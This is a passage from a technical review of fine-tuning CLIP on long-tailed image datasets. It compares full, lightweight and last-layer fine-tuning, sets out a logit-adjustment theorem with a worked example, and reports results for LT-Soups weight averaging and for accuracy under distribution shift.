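A class with only five images in ImageNet-LT may have many in CLIP's pretraining data, which would explain why zero-shot accuracy is nearly the same in all three groups. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a class's frequency in the pretraining data and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on it.

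Some of the accuracy on rare classes also comes from the captions. When Shi and colleagues started the last layer from random weights instead, lightweight fine-tuning reached only 64.4% accuracy on rare classes, while accuracy on common classes hardly changed.

### Separated classes with mismatched features

Shi and colleagues made two measurements on the feature vectors to find out why full fine-tuning harmed rare classes. They first compared the classes' average vectors. Full fine-tuning made these nearly orthogonal, so it separated the classes well.

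They then measured how closely individual images matched their class average. After full fine-tuning, the training images of rare classes lay close to their class average, but the test images were much more spread out. After lightweight fine-tuning, the distributions for training and test images nearly overlapped, and the classes were about as well separated as after full fine-tuning.

In a class with five training images, each image makes up a fifth of the training average, so it would lie closer to that average than a new image would, even if fine-tuning had distorted nothing. But lightweight fine-tuning used the same few images without producing a large mismatch, so small class size alone cannot explain the result.

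The mismatch resembles the feature deviation in networks trained from scratch on long-tailed CIFAR-10, except that CLIP's features were good before fine-tuning on the long-tailed data began.

### Why correcting for class frequency is not enough

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, the earlier paper that *LIFT+* extends, includes a short theorem about what this mismatch does to logit adjustment. Let $p_{\text{train}}(f \mid y)$ be the density of class $y$'s training features at $f$, and $p_{\text{test}}(f \mid y)$ the density of its test features. Their ratio is

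$$\zeta_y(f) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(f \mid y)}{p_{\text{test}}(f \mid y)}.$$

For a network trained in the ordinary way on data with class frequencies $\pi_y$, Bayes' rule gives the correct score on a balanced test set:

$$\text{correct score of class } y = \text{logit of class } y - \ln \pi_y - \ln \zeta_y(f).$$

Logit adjustment subtracts $\ln \pi_y$ but not $\ln \zeta_y$. This is enough if every class looks the same in training and testing, because $\zeta_y$ is then 1 and $\ln \zeta_y$ is 0. If a new image of a rare class has features that are uncommon among that class's training images, $\zeta_y$ is below 1 and the adjusted score is too low.

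In the earlier example, two overlapping classes are centred at −2 and +2, and logit adjustment puts the boundary at 0, which gives 97.7% accuracy on both. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the rare class's training features centred at +2 but its test features centred at +1, while the common class stays the same.

With the boundary at 0, accuracy on the rare class drops to 84.1%. For that class, $\ln \zeta = x - 1.5$, so the correct difference between the two scores is

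$$4x - (x - 1.5) = 3x + 1.5,$$

which puts the boundary at −0.5.

| Boundary | Common class | Rare class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (corrected for frequency only) | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| −0.5 (corrected for frequency and mismatch) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

A stronger frequency correction could also move the boundary to −0.5. But a researcher couldn't tell from the training images that it is needed, because their features are still centred at +2, and would need held-out images of the rare class to choose the strength. Even at the best boundary, accuracy stays below 97.7% because the test features of the two classes are now closer together.

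Lightweight fine-tuning still needs the correction for class frequency. With an ordinary loss, the *LIFT+* model reached 86.0% accuracy on common classes and 43.3% on rare ones. With logit adjustment, it reached 81.0% and 73.4%.

### How much the mismatch explains

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. Training accuracy helps test whether a mismatch between training and test features explains the errors, because the mismatch cannot by itself cause mistakes on the training images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* reports training and test accuracy on ImageNet-LT, shown here as training → test.

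| Method | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Full, best learning rate | 92.3% → 80.8% | 72.8% → 52.1% |
| Full, same learning rate as lightweight | 91.8% → 70.3% | 86.0% → 43.4% |
| Last layer only, best learning rate | 83.2% → 76.6% | 91.7% → 67.2% |
| Lightweight | 86.8% → 80.2% | 88.9% → 71.5% |

At its best learning rate, full fine-tuning was 19 points less accurate than lightweight fine-tuning on test images from rare classes. It was also 16 points less accurate on training images from those classes, so worse generalization from training to test images can't explain most of the gap. The network may not have finished learning the rare classes after only ten passes through the data.

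With the same learning rate as lightweight fine-tuning, full fine-tuning fitted the training images from rare classes much better but did even worse on new images from those classes. The gap between training and test accuracy was 43 points for full fine-tuning and 17 for lightweight fine-tuning. The mismatch is a more convincing explanation here.

However, a large gap can occur without any change in the features. Last-layer training keeps the features fixed, yet its gap on rare classes was 24.5 points, larger than that of full fine-tuning at its best learning rate.

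Full fine-tuning does not always harm rare classes more than common ones. On iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of species photographs, it reached 70.3% accuracy on common classes and 72.7% on rare ones. Last-layer training reached 46.7% and 62.1%, and lightweight fine-tuning reached 72.4% and 81.1%. CLIP is poor at recognizing these species before fine-tuning. Even a larger version has a zero-shot accuracy of just 5.8%, so full fine-tuning has less to damage and the features need to change more.

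### Averaging models trained on less imbalanced data

The best method also depends on how many of the classes are rare. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) built versions of CIFAR-100 with 11 different proportions of common classes, from about 5 to about 95 of the 100, each at imbalance ratios of 50, 100 and 250. A class counted as common if it had more than 100 training images.

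Across all these versions, full fine-tuning averaged 87.0% accuracy on common classes and 70.2% on rare ones, while lightweight fine-tuning averaged 84.3% and 76.4%. Overall accuracy was higher with lightweight fine-tuning when most classes were rare and with full fine-tuning when most were common.

Arithmetic explains much of this reversal. Full fine-tuning gains 2.7 points on each common class and loses 6.2 on each rare one. If those differences stayed constant, it would have the higher overall accuracy whenever more than about 70 of the 100 classes were common.

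LT-Soups tries to combine the advantages of both methods by averaging the weights of several fully fine-tuned models. For ImageNet-LT, it works as follows:

1. Build seven training subsets with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, by leaving out images of the larger classes.
2. Fine-tune two copies of CLIP on different random samples of each subset and average their weights.
3. Merge the results one at a time, starting from the original CLIP and moving from the most balanced subset to the least. Each merge keeps 70% of the running average and adds 30% of the next model.
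4. Retrain the last layer on the full dataset with logit adjustment.

After the seventh merge, the encoder's weights are 30% from the most imbalanced subset, 21% from the one before it, and so on, with about 8% from the original CLIP. The result is a single network, so it classifies an image as quickly as any of the models merged into it.

The next table gives accuracy on common classes followed by accuracy on rare ones.

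| Dataset | Full | Lightweight | LT-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | 88.1%, 69.3% | 85.2%, 77.1% | 88.2%, 78.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 79.8%, 63.9% | 80.2%, 71.5% | 81.2%, 70.7% |
| Places-LT | 49.9%, 41.4% | 51.3%, 50.5% | 51.2%, 50.3% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.7%, 75.3% | 72.4%, 81.1% | 76.7%, 78.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 43.8%, 20.0% | 43.3%, 25.5% | 42.4%, 30.9% |

LT-Soups was more accurate than full fine-tuning on rare classes in all five datasets, and less accurate on common classes only in the X-ray dataset. It reduced the trade-off between accuracy on common and rare classes but didn't always remove it. On iNaturalist, it was 4.3 points more accurate than lightweight fine-tuning on common classes but 2.9 points less accurate on rare ones. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

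Most of LT-Soups' benefit may come from averaging the models' weights. In a test on Tiny-ImageNet, full fine-tuning reached 67.7% accuracy on classes with 100 or fewer training images. Averaging 16 models trained on the full long-tailed set raised this to 73.0%, and LT-Soups, also with 16 models, reached 75.2%. Averaging also keeps the weights closer to the original CLIP. By the paper's measure, their distance from it was 35.4 after full fine-tuning, 12.1 with LT-Soups and 10.3 after lightweight fine-tuning.

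The harm from full fine-tuning also varies with the training settings. On ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning reached 63.9% accuracy on rare classes in *LT-Soups* but only 52.1% in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*. Both papers started from the same version of CLIP and corrected for class frequency, but they used different optimisers and learning rates.

### Sketches, new photographs and corrupted images

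All the results so far come from test images of the same kind as the training images. *Focal-SAM* also trained CLIP on ImageNet-LT and tested it on different kinds of images, and it reports the results by class size. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. The table adds ImageNet-C results for lightweight fine-tuning to the earlier ones for full fine-tuning.

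| Fine-tuning and test images | Common | Rare | Points lost (common, rare) | Share lost (common, rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, sketches | 79.9% → 42.9% | 51.0% → 21.4% | 37.0, 29.6 | 46%, 58% |
| Full, new photographs | 79.9% → 70.1% | 51.0% → 45.2% | 9.8, 5.8 | 12%, 11% |
| Full, corrupted images | 79.9% → 50.3% | 51.0% → 26.1% | 29.6, 24.9 | 37%, 49% |
| Lightweight, sketches | 79.7% → 46.4% | 72.8% → 45.7% | 33.3, 27.1 | 42%, 37% |
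| Lightweight, new photographs | 79.7% → 70.4% | 72.8% → 64.7% | 9.3, 8.1 | 12%, 11% |
| Lightweight, corrupted images | 79.7% → 52.6% | 72.8% → 47.3% | 27.1, 25.5 | 34%, 35% |

Common classes lost more percentage points in every row. Rare classes lost a clearly larger share of their accuracy than common classes only after full fine-tuning, and only on sketches and corrupted images. After lightweight fine-tuning, they lost a smaller share on sketches and about the same share on the other two sets.

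The low starting accuracy of rare classes is more than enough to explain the larger share they lost after full fine-tuning, so the larger loss does not mean that the shift affected their features more. If, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation, the gap between the true-class logit and the largest other logit is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the fall from 79.9% to 42.9% on common classes corresponds to a reduction in this gap of about one standard deviation. The same reduction would take rare classes from 51.0% to about 16%, which is lower than the 21.4% they scored.

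These are total losses, not rates of decline, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT, so it doesn't measure how pretraining affects the decline. CLIP's pretraining data may have included drawings of many of these classes. This could protect rare classes in particular, because their few fine-tuning images are less likely to include unusual views or styles.

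Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP on a wider range of changed images, including the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, but they trained those models on the standard ImageNet and studied long-tailed data separately. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP on sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the existing methods they compared, including LoRA, was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on these other styles. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce accuracy under shift even when the method changes few weights.
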